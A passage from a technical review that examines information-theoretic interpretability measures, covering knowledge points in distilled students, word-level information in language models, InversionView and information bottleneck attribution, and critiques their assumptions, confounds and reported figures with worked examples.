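| Birds, second layer | 34.62 | 32.92 | 23.31 | 36.83 |
| Birds, third layer | 33.97 | 29.78 | 23.26 | 32.32 |
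| Mammals, first layer | 36.80 | 35.98 | 36.47 | 56.29 |
| Mammals, second layer | 38.76 | 42.74 | 36.35 | 37.79 |

On the birds, the students still had more knowledge points than the baseline, so pretraining doesn't account for the whole effect. But their advantage at the first layer shrank from 21 points to 7. On the mammals, the first-layer advantage disappeared (35.98 against 36.47), though the student was ahead at the second layer. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photographs, may explain part of the difference between the datasets. Zhang and colleagues used it for these teachers, but mention it for students and baselines only on the mammals and Pascal VOC, so the bird teacher may have had an advantage over the baseline even without ImageNet.

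On the mammal images, the student had more knowledge points than its teacher at the second layer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the teacher's higher background average. But under their formula, a higher background average makes it easier for a cell to qualify as a knowledge point, so this alone would raise the teacher's count.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that pretraining can produce similar effects without distillation. It compared a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet from scratch. The pretrained network gained object knowledge points faster and dropped fewer of them during training. The second and third hypotheses attribute these same advantages to imitation. A better baseline for the main experiments would have started from the same ImageNet weights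 as the teacher.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, measured how a teacher's extra training data affects the student's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, distillation raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when student and teacher had the same training data. When the student had a tenth of the teacher's data, distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 35.4 percent. They also tested teachers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Distillation helped on five small datasets but lowered accuracy from 81.8 to 75.1 percent on the largest, which had 75,750 photographs of food. Students can benefit from what a teacher learned from additional data, but this explanation of distillation is different from the three hypotheses.

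CID's sensitivity to the scale of individual hidden units may also confound the comparison. In the earlier example, halving one of two hidden units moved the pixels' scores apart by 0.69 nats, more than three times the threshold b. A student trained to match its teacher's features also copies the scale of each hidden unit, while the baseline's scales come from its own training. Some of the difference in knowledge points could therefore come from scale alone.

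### Imitating outputs

Zhang and colleagues limit their explanation to students that imitate features with many dimensions. They expect a student that imitates only a short list of class scores to learn little about its teacher's features and to concentrate on easy examples. To test this, they distilled four students from the output of teachers that sorted MSCOCO photographs into ten classes. All four had fewer object knowledge points than their baselines, for example 30.96 against 36.20 for VGG-11.

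This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, but it makes the first hypothesis hard to refute. They count more knowledge points as confirmation when the teacher's output has 200 dimensions, as on the bird images, and fewer as confirmation when it has ten, but they don't say at what size the prediction changes. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that training image networks to imitate a teacher's outputs also made their features more similar to the teacher's, especially when the student had little data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, distilled students that started from different random weights had much more similar features than students trained on labels. A ten-class output can therefore shape a student's features more than Zhang and colleagues assume.

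### Text and point clouds

For text, word embeddings take the place of grid cells. Zhang and colleagues used the language model BERT and marked by hand which words were relevant to the task. For questions about a passage, these were words related to the answer, and for film reviews, words that express a sentiment.

On the questions, the student had 8.46 relevant knowledge points and a λ of 0.48, while the baseline had 3.58 and a λ of 0.29. Slightly more than half of the student's knowledge points were still words marked as irrelevant. On the reviews, the student had more relevant knowledge points than the baseline (1.31 against 0.68) but also more irrelevant ones (1.13 against 0.79). The teachers were BERT models pretrained on large amounts of text, whereas the students and baselines were trained only on the task's own examples, so this comparison has the same confound as the one for images.

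For point clouds, Zhang and colleagues trained the teachers on all the training data, and the students and baselines on a random 10 percent, to make the teachers better. Lanzillotta and colleagues found some of the largest gains from distillation in this situation. Even so, the student had more object knowledge points than the baseline in only five of eight comparisons. At the first fully connected layer of PointNet++, the student had 51.15 and the baseline 16.04, but at the second fully connected layer of DGCNN, the student had 54.25 and the baseline 119.08. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hypotheses hold "in general", which is too strong for the first hypothesis.

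### Grid cells and concepts

Cheng and colleagues called the qualifying cells "visual concepts" and gave heads and tails of birds as examples. The 2022 paper calls them "knowledge points", which is a safer name because the method doesn't check whether several cells belong to the same thing. A bird's head that covers six cells can count six times, while a beak and an eye in the same cell count once. A bird that fills more of the photograph can also have more knowledge points without the network having learned anything more about it.

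Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the grid to check that their conclusions held. For VGG-16 on the bird images, the student had more object knowledge points than the baseline at every size they tested.

| Grid | Student | Baseline | Student, share of all cells | Baseline, share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 10.06 | 6.47 | 16% | 10% |
| 16 × 16 | 43.77 | 22.50 | 17% | 9% |
| 28 × 28 | 82.70 | 50.77 | 11% | 6% |

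Both counts behave more like measures of area than counts of concepts. They rise about eightfold from the coarsest grid to the finest, while the number of cells rises twelvefold. A count of concepts should stay about the same when the grid gets finer, since the network and the photographs don't change.

The threshold matters less for the comparison between the student and the baseline. With b = 0.15, the student had 54.53 object knowledge points and the baseline had 26.43, a lead of 106 percent. With b = 0.25, they had 34.73 and 19.90, a lead of 75 percent. At the lowest threshold, however, the student also had more background knowledge points than the baseline (14.37 against 13.37).

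Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, counted differently and got the opposite result. They compared 20 baselines, 20 students and 20 teachers on CIFAR-100. They took the 50 directions along which each network's features vary most, grouped similar directions across networks, and counted how many groups were active for each photograph. The average was about 71 for baselines, 60 for students and 59 for teachers. They conclude that distillation teaches a network to rely on a smaller set of features that it can reuse across many photographs.

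Both results can be true, because one direction in the feature can respond to many cells of a photograph. A student might use more of the bird while describing it with fewer features. The lower number may also partly reflect how Kang and Kim combine networks, since they count a feature as active if at least one network in a group uses it. If students resemble each other more than baselines do, as Lanzillotta and colleagues found, 20 students will use fewer distinct features in total than 20 baselines, even if each student uses as many as a baseline.

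## Measuring what language models keep of each word

CID developed from a measure for text that Guan and colleagues presented in 2019. The earlier measure scores each word by how much noise can be added to its embedding before a hidden state (the usual name for a feature in a language model) moves far from its original value. Most later studies instead measure how well someone could identify a word from the hidden states.

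### From a corpus to a single word

Guan and colleagues start with all the sentences a model might receive, X, and the hidden states S they produce at one layer. The information that the layer discards, H(X|S), is an average over hidden states:

H(X|S) = ∫ p(s) H(X|s) ds.

Each sentence x therefore has its own term, H(X|s), where s = Φ(x) is its hidden state and Φ is the network's computation up to that layer. This term is the uncertainty about which sentence produced s. To divide it among the words, Guan and colleagues assume that the words are independent, as many attribution methods do:

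H(X|s) = Σ H(Xᵢ|s).

The formula holds only if the words are independent once the state is known, which is a stronger condition than independence in ordinary text. Suppose a state is equally likely to have come from "not bad" or "very good". The uncertainty about the phrase is 1 bit, but the formula counts 1 bit for each word, even though knowing either word determines the other. The sum of the separate entropies is never less than the joint entropy, so splitting the entropy by word can overstate but not understate what a state discards.

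### Learning the noise

The distribution of possible words given a state is too complex to calculate, so Guan and colleagues approximate it with Gaussian noise around the actual word. Each word has one noise level σᵢ, which applies to all K numbers in its embedding. The entropy of the noise stands in for the information discarded:

H(Xᵢ|s) ≈ K log σᵢ + (K/2) log(2πe).

An optimiser chooses the noise levels by minimising

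L(σ) = −Σ log σᵢ + (1/(Kλ)) E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²,

where x̃ is the noisy sentence, σ_S² is the variance of the hidden states, estimated from a sample, and λ is a positive weight. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises movement of the state. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "It is very funny!", in which "It" can carry a lot of noise and "funny" very little.

Nothing in the loss says how far the state may move. In a linear layer, λ settles this indirectly. If Jᵢ is the part of the Jacobian that belongs to word i, the best noise level is

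σᵢ² = Kλσ_S² / (2‖Jᵢ‖²),

and a sentence of n words always moves the state by nKλσ_S²/2 on average, in squared distance. Two linear layers with the same λ therefore have the same tolerance relative to the variance of their states. Changing λ changes every score, however. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a value of λ four times as large doubles each σᵢ and adds 532 nats to the information that each word appears to lose.

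Nonlinear layers have a more serious problem. The hidden states of an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, always lie between −1 and 1. Noise can therefore move a state only a limited distance, which limits the penalty for moving it, but the reward for adding noise is unlimited. As a result, the loss is lowest when the noise on every word is infinite. An optimiser that starts with little noise may stop at a local minimum before then, but how far the state has moved by that point depends on the layer.

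This supports Ma and colleagues' objection that the measure, unlike CID, has no fixed tolerance. A word might seem to lose information between two layers only because the optimiser allowed the second layer's output to change more.

### Experiments with early models

Guan and colleagues tested models that are now mainly of historical interest, including LSTMs, convolutional networks (CNNs), small transformers and BERT, a 2018 transformer pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained on each task.

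One experiment used a task with a known solution, reversing sequences of the words a, b, c and d. A two-layer LSTM learned the task and reached 81.21 percent accuracy on new sequences. Its encoder read the original sequence and its decoder wrote the reversed one. After the decoder had received its third word, b, the last hidden layer mainly encoded c and b from the decoder and a, b and c from the encoder. This fits a sensible procedure in which the network uses the latest decoder words to find its place in the original and then outputs the next word, a. Gradients showed the same pattern less clearly, and LRP did not show it. The comparison was visual, so it suggests that the measure picks out the right words but doesn't test whether it gives the right amount of information for each.

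Guan and colleagues then trained a four-layer LSTM on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The measured information about the words fell gradually from layer to layer, while gradients and LRP gave no coherent pattern. Information theory requires a fall here because each complete layer depends only on the one before. A rise would therefore have shown that the measure was wrong, but the measure could still be wrong about how much information is lost.

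The measure also changed with regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In a three-layer transformer with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, the last layer encoded only the word "rare" from an example review. With half the penalty, it also encoded "charm" but still not "memorable". Guan and colleagues recommend a smaller penalty for such models, though the models' lower accuracy would have led to the same advice.

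For the main comparison, they trained four models on SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing). CoLA scores are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA correlation | QQP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 0.611 | 91.3% |
| Transformer | 82.5% | 0.156 | 76.4% |
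| LSTM | 84.9% | 0.130 | 86.6% |
| CNN | 82.0% | 0.099 | 81.0% |

In 100 sentences from SST-2, the words that BERT used most for its predictions included "film", "little" and "comedy". The other models relied more on words such as "and", "the" and "a". The LSTM and the CNN tended to use runs of neighbouring words, while the two transformers used scattered ones. In the example review, BERT dropped "to" and "it" in its early layers and "enough" in its late layers, but kept "charm" and "memorable". The LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". Another analysis uses a concept database to examine which of a word's attributes a state encodes.

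Guan and colleagues conclude that BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words early. Their comparison can't establish this, because BERT was pretrained and the other three models were trained from scratch. Pretraining could have caused both BERT's higher accuracy and its better choice of which words to discard.

Guan and colleagues also followed two models during training. In the LSTM, the amount of information kept about the input rose and then fell. They suggest that the network first passes on as much of the input as possible and later discards what it doesn't need. BERT changed little except in its last few layers, as expected of a model that had already learned most of what it needed.

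### DeepNLPVis

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNLPVis, a visual tool based on a modified version of the measure. The modified version adds noise to a word's hidden state at a chosen layer and records how the model's prediction changes, so it measures what the later layers use instead of what the earlier ones kept. The tool also estimates how much information about each word has reached the hidden states of the other words. It groups neighbouring words into a phrase when their states draw on similar words.

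DeepNLPVis shows the results at three levels: a map of all the training texts, a diagram of how words combine in one text, and a view of how a single word's role changes with its context. In one case study, an expert used it to find out why BERT misjudged some film reviews. The model treated "dvd" as a negative word because 39 negative training examples contained it and only 14 positive ones did. After the expert removed two such words from the data and corrected two contradictory labels, the model correctly classified eight of the reviews it had previously misjudged.

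The expert then added small trainable modules to BERT's last four layers, and accuracy rose from 93.23 to 93.92 percent. Li and colleagues describe this as test accuracy, but the percentages match 813 and 819 correct answers on the 872 validation sentences, and no whole number of correct answers on the 1,821 test sentences gives either percentage. The gain of six correct answers may be due to chance.

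DeepNLPVis also colours each word by the class it supports. Its formula counts a word as supporting the predicted class if adding noise to the word's state lowers the average score for that class. In a linear model, Gaussian noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the average stays the same. In a model that adds up the words' contributions and converts the total into a probability, noise on any word moves the average towards 0.5. Suppose "laudable" contributes 3 and "static" contributes −1, for a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the contribution of "static" lowers the average to 0.84, so the formula counts "static" as a positive word even though its contribution is negative.

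This matters for one case study. In a review that BERT rated positive, the phrase "the film is static" changed from negative to positive at layer 8. The expert took this as evidence that BERT had understood the word "though" at the start of the sentence. But the formula could produce the same change even if BERT had not, because the layers after layer 8 may behave more like a simple sum.

### Clustering hidden states

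In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita, Sennrich and Titov estimated how much of a token's identity remains in its own hidden state. Earlier studies of small networks had sorted each unit's activation into bins. With 512 hidden units per layer, even two bins per unit would give 2⁵¹² possible combinations, so Voita and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters instead.

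The estimate uses the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted into 10,000 clusters. It is the mutual information between a token and its cluster number. If every cluster contained only one kind of token, the estimate would equal the entropy of the tokens, which is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In a cluster made up equally of "is" and "was", 1 bit of uncertainty about the token remains.

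Voita and colleagues compared three six-layer transformers with the same architecture, initial weights and training data but different objectives:

- The language model predicted the next token. Information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer.
- The translation model turned English into German. The information fell much less, probably because the decoder needs to know the exact words.
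- The masked language model restored tokens that the researchers had hidden or replaced. The information fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The recovery is possible because each state belongs to one position, and a position can regain information from the others. In a separate test, the researchers replaced tokens at random, and information about the replacement fell while information about the original token rose. The masked language model was therefore reconstructing the original token rather than simply preserving its input.

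Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample in so many dimensions. They checked the result by taking 1,000 occurrences of a word, adding 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and counting how many of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves from the two methods looked very similar. But both methods rely on distances between states, so they can miss information that affects the state only slightly.

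Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, applied the clustering method to LSTM classifiers. They wanted each hidden state to preserve its word so that people could interpret the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each position. On a version of the film review data, the ordinary classifier scored 2.32. Adding the masked-word objective raised this to 3.66, and adding each word's embedding directly to its hidden state raised it to 5.06. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the ordinary classifier had discarded much of this word information without becoming more accurate.

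### Token information in larger models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning is Forgetting* that clustering and binning need too much memory for large language models, so they use a softer form of binning. They scale each hidden state to length 1, compare its direction with a set of random directions, and assign it partly to each one, with larger shares for closer directions. Averaging the shares over many tokens gives a probability distribution, whose entropy is easy to calculate. The mutual information is the entropy for all tokens minus the average entropy within a kind of token.

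The result depends on a temperature setting, which controls how sharply the method favours close directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a state and a random direction is typically about 0.016 from zero, so a high temperature would make all the shares nearly equal and the measured information would fall to almost zero. Conklin and colleagues calibrate the temperature so that they can compare models with states of different sizes.

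They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through training and measured it on 10,000 samples of web text. The information in its states first grew, then the information about the input slowly fell. Guan and colleagues had reported the same sequence for their LSTM, using a very different measure. Smaller models compressed their input poorly late in training.

Conklin and colleagues also divide the information about the output by the information about the input, and treat a ratio of 1 as optimal compression. Most of their results use single tokens for both input and output. But a state also draws on earlier words that help predict the next token, so the ratio could exceed 1. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing models, but 1 is not a true limit.

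*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the entropy of the states themselves, in Llama 3.2-1B run on 262,144 texts. At each layer, the entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It was higher in deeper layers and levelled off later there. Higher entropy in deeper layers is compatible with the loss of token identity that Voita and colleagues found, because a state can lose information about its own token while gaining information about the context. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed capacity at each layer, though it may partly reflect the limits of the binary code used to measure the entropy.

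Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained a linear decoder to recover tokens from the states just before a model's last layer. If the decoder is right with probability P and the vocabulary has V equally common tokens, the average information per token is at least about

P log(V − 1) − H_b(P),

where H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P. For V = 32,000 and P = 0.77, this gives 10.7 of a possible 15 bits. But real tokens are not equally common. If a single token made up 77 percent of a text, a decoder could reach P = 0.77 by always guessing it, and the formula would still credit the state with 10.7 bits.

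The table shows two scores for news texts. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the decoder recovers. BLEU-1 measures the overlap of individual words.

| Model | Type | Token F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | encoder-only | 0.888 | 0.544 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder-only | 0.877 | 0.822 |
| OPT | decoder-only | 0.818 | 0.761 |
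| Mistral | decoder-only | 0.782 | 0.730 |
| Llama 2 | decoder-only | 0.769 | 0.714 |
| GPT-Neo | decoder-only | 0.768 | 0.704 |
| Falcon | decoder-only | 0.706 | 0.657 |

Encoder-only models, which see the words on both sides of each token, had the highest F1 scores. But DistilBERT came first on F1 and last on BLEU-1, so the ranking depends partly on which score is used. In decoder-only models, recovery improved through the earlier layers and worsened in the late ones, a decline that Wang and colleagues call forgetting. The difference between the two types fits the results from 2019, since the encoder-only models learned to restore masked words while the decoder-only models learned to predict the next word. The exact states of decoder-only models almost surely still identify the prompt, though, so a lower score means only that the tokens are harder to recover with a linear decoder.

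### Texts that share an activation

Noise on embeddings has a weakness that is specific to text. A noisy pixel is still a pixel, but a noisy embedding usually matches no word at all. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoid this by looking for real inputs that produce nearly the same activation. For an activation z, they define the set

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. This is the same kind of set that CID approximates with noise, but it contains only valid inputs. Whatever all the members have in common is information that the activation encodes, and whatever varies freely among them is information it has discarded.

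The set is usually too large to list, so Huang and colleagues train a second language model to generate inputs from an activation. They run each generated input through the original model and measure how far the resulting activation is from z. This check catches wrong inputs, but the generator may miss whole groups of valid ones, which would make the activation appear to encode more than it does. Huang and colleagues tested for such gaps by listing every input in one case and by constructing counterexamples.

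The simplest test used a two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter appears in a string, with 99.53 percent accuracy. The test set ε to 0.1, or 10 percent of the activation's length. For a string with three copies of "g", the set at one point in the first layer contained strings with three or four copies. After the next processing step, only strings with three copies remained, so the network had made the count more precise. In the second layer, the strings still had three copies of a letter, but it could be almost any letter. There were 26 possible letters and counts from 1 to 9, so the first layer encoded about 7.9 bits about the letter and count together. If the second layer had discarded the letter completely, 3.2 bits would have remained.

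Another small transformer added three-digit numbers with 98.01 percent accuracy. InversionView showed that the part of the network that predicts the first digit of the answer didn't reliably receive the carry from the ones column. In 254 + 347 = 601, for example, the carry from the ones raises the sum of the tens digits from 9 to 10, which changes the first digit from 5 to 6. Huang and colleagues found that this failure explained all of the model's mistakes. In both tasks, they confirmed the flow of information by replacing activations with those from other inputs and observing how the answer changed.

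Researchers also used InversionView to examine 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which are components that move information between positions. These heads help the model finish a sentence with the right name. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". Earlier researchers had worked out what these heads do through a series of specially designed experiments. InversionView led to a different interpretation for only three of them.

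InversionView produces a set of texts rather than a score, and a person or another language model has to work out what the texts have in common. The result also depends on the tolerance ε, which Huang and colleagues adjusted until the sets showed coherent concepts. This makes the sets easier to interpret but favours activations and tolerances whose sets match human ideas. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined only a few of its attention heads.

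## Measuring in bits what a prediction needs

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) estimates how much information a network's later layers need from each part of an image to predict a given class. It replaces as much of one layer's activations with noise as it can while preserving the prediction, then measures the remaining information in bits. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Restricting the Flow*. The method needs a target class for each image but no annotated concepts.

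IBA measures what information the output needs from a layer by adding noise to the layer's feature while holding the prediction steady. CID instead adds noise to the pixels and holds the feature steady, which measures what information the layer takes from the input.

CID and IBA can disagree completely. Suppose a layer copies a 1,024-pixel photograph with a total brightness of 700, and the later layers again apply the label "overexposed" only above 900. Every pixel has the same low CID. But IBA can replace all the pixels with noise of average brightness 0.5, which brings the total to about 512 and leaves the label unchanged. Every pixel therefore scores zero bits, even though the network normally adds them all up.

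### Mixing activations with noise

Schulz and colleagues first estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation R over many images. They then replace the activation with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser chooses a λ for every activation by minimising

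Loss = cross-entropy + β × information.

The cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network gives to the target class, and β sets the price of information.

In the main version, the optimiser starts at λ ≈ 0.993 and takes ten steps for each image, with ten noisy copies per step, so a map takes 100 runs of the network, as with CID. Schulz and colleagues blur the λ values slightly because some layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map. They sum the information across all channels at each location and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

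A second version, the readout bottleneck, trains another network to predict λ, so it needs no optimisation for each new image. It scored worse than the first version in most tests. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) also found the readout bottleneck's maps less clear and consistent than those optimised for each input.

### The cost of one activation

IBA measures information with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

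KL = log(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − ½.

If an activation has the value r, Z is Gaussian with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. IBA compares this with pure noise, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The means differ by λ(r − μ). Writing t = (r − μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean, we get

KL = −log(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²t² − 1].

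For example, take an activation of 5 with μ = 2, σ = 1.5 and λ = 0.5. Then t = 2, and Z has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.75. The KL divergence from N(μ, σ²) is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 1 − 1) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. The table gives the divergence in bits for other values.

| λ | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 (start) | 6.50 | 7.21 | 9.35 |

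At λ = 1 the score is infinite, for the same reason that the exact mutual information of a deterministic layer is usually infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the noise level at each location as the attribution. The table shows that the score also depends on how far the activation is from its mean. At the same noise level, an activation two standard deviations from its mean can score more than twice as high as an average one.

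### An upper bound on average

The mutual information between R and Z depends on P(Z), the distribution of Z over all images, which nobody can calculate for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z), a set of independent Gaussians with the means and standard deviations of the original activations. They show that

I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

IBA uses only the first term. The second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the first term is an upper bound on the mutual information.

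Suppose an activation is Gaussian across images and λ is always 0.5. Mixing the activation with independent noise halves its variance, so Q(Z) is too wide. The true mutual information is 0.5 bits, but IBA gives an average of 0.64. Redundancy widens the gap. If two hidden units always have the same value and receive separate noise, Z carries 0.79 bits about them, but IBA gives 1.28.

This bound applies to the average over images, but an attribution map describes one image, so a single score can be too low. In the Gaussian example, an activation two standard deviations above its mean scores 1.18 bits when compared with Q(Z) but 1.58 bits when compared with the true P(Z).

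The number of bits depends heavily on β, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models, images and regions. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, where k is the number of activations in the layer.

| β | Information per activation | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100.0% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

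Accuracy is above 96 percent in the first three rows, but the measured information differs by a factor of more than five. The number of bits a prediction "needs" therefore means little unless β is also given.

The totals are also far larger than the task requires. The layer has 401,408 activations (28 × 28 locations × 512 channels). If the figures are in nats, β = 10/k lets through about 57,000 bits, but identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes only about 10 bits. Redundancy explains some of the excess, and ten optimisation steps may not reach the minimum.

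The reported figures may even be half the correct values. At the starting value of λ, the formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per activation, but Schulz and colleagues report 2.5. Their figure would be correct if the noise had a variance of (1 − λ)σ² instead of (1 − λ)²σ². Such an error wouldn't change which β gives more information, but it matters because the method's main advantage is its units.

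### What a score near zero guarantees

According to Schulz and colleagues, the network doesn't need a region with a score of zero to make its prediction. A score of zero requires λ = 0, so the later layers received only noise from that region and the network still made its prediction. Schulz and colleagues add that the network might use the region when there is no noise, as the brightness example shows.

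In practice, scores are never exactly zero. Ten steps of the usual size reduce λ to about 0.007, which gives a typical activation a score of about 0.0001 bits. Over 401,408 activations, these scores add up to 39 bits, which in principle is more than enough to identify the class. A large region may therefore matter even if it looks blank on the map, and the safest check is to set λ to exactly zero there and run the network again.

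The guarantee also covers locations in the layer, not the pixels beneath them. In ResNet-50, each location fills an area of 8 by 8 pixels on the map but responds to a larger part of the photograph. A pixel under a blank area of the map can still affect the prediction through neighbouring locations.

The optimiser may also remove duplicate evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the prediction, replacing one with noise can save information, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) designed a controlled test for such cases in *Do Explanations Explain?* They optimise two patches on an image of random noise so that either patch alone gives the same class score as both together. An attribution should then give the patches equal credit, but a map that shows only what is sufficient can leave one out.

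IBA may preserve a prediction that the network did not originally make. ResNet-50 classified 76.0 percent of the images correctly without noise and 98.4 percent with noise at β = 10/k. The optimiser had evidently raised the probability of the correct class by removing evidence for other classes. For an image that the network originally misclassified, such a map shows how the network could have reached the right answer but does not explain the error.

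### Tests against ten other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs and three metrics.

Sensitivity-n blacks out n randomly chosen pixels and records how far the class score drops. It repeats this for many sets of pixels and calculates the correlation between the drop in score and the total attribution of the blacked-out pixels. IBA did best on both networks once the test blacked out more than about 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels.

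The degradation test divides the image into tiles and replaces them one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse order. A good map produces a fast drop in the first case and a slow one in the second. The score is the area between the two curves.

The score in the bounding-box test is the share of the n highest-rated pixels that lie inside the box around the main object, where n is the number of pixels in the box. The table compares the best version of IBA with the best baseline.

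| Test | IBA | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.573 | 0.565 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| Bounding box, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| Bounding box, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 |

IBA won five of these six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.004 to Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified form of backpropagation. But most of the degradation margins are small, and tuning alone could account for those wins. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score, while they ran the other methods with the settings their authors had recommended.

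The bounding-box margins are too large to dismiss in this way but, as with CID, finding objects well doesn't show that IBA finds what the network uses. IBA also passed a basic check that some popular methods fail. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the network's weights, IBA's maps changed substantially, while those from guided backpropagation and LRP stayed similar.

### Carrying the bottleneck back to the pixels

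IBA's maps are blurry because they come from a layer with far fewer locations than the image has pixels. Earlier layers have more locations, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, show that moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer makes the maps worse. In their example, a broom stands out when the bottleneck is in a deep layer of VGG-16 and fades as the bottleneck moves towards the input. They attribute this to the Gaussian reference Q(Z), which overstates the information more in early layers. The optimiser then adds more noise, even to the parts that matter.

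Their method, InputIBA, places a bottleneck on the pixels in three steps:

1. It runs ordinary IBA on a deep layer to find which activations the prediction needs.
2. It trains a generator to add noise to the image so that the deep layer's activations have the same distribution as in the first step. This gives a preliminary mask λ_G over the pixels.
3. It optimises a final mask Λ over the pixels, using the noisy image from the second step as the reference instead of plain Gaussian noise.

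With the new reference, the method measures only the information that the final mask adds to what the second step has already let through. If λ_G = 1 for a pixel, for example, the third step's formula for information gives zero for every value of Λ below 1. InputIBA displays the mask itself, a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so it gains detail but no longer gives a score in bits.

Two further tests compare the methods by average class probability. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image in order of importance, so higher is better. Deletion replaces pixels with black in the same order, so lower is better. InputIBA and IBA scored almost the same on insertion (0.710 and 0.713), but InputIBA was clearly better on deletion (0.045 against 0.090).

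InputIBA also located objects more precisely. The original bounding-box test depends only on the ranking of pixels, so a map can get a perfect score even if every background pixel has a quarter of the maximum attribution. Zhang and colleagues' replacement measures the share of attribution inside the box at many thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476 on this metric, and IBA scored 0.356.

InputIBA can also explain networks whose layers don't preserve the layout of the input. When both methods were applied to an LSTM reading a film review, IBA gave every word a high score, while InputIBA picked out relevant ones. InputIBA's main drawback is that it is slow, taking 24 seconds to produce a single map for VGG-16 on a powerful graphics card.

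### The choice of layer

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT and found that the results depended strongly on the layer. On film reviews, IBA identified important words best when applied after layers 1, 8 and 9 of 12. They used layer 9 to compare IBA with integrated gradients and LIME, removing the 11 percent of tokens each method ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the target class fell.

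| Dataset | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| MNLI, matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| RTE (the same task, smaller dataset) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

IBA did best on the first three datasets and worst on AG News, although Jiang and colleagues claim that it outperforms both methods on all four. By layer 9, each token's state also contains information about other tokens, so a high score shows that the prediction needs the state at that position, though not necessarily because of the word there.

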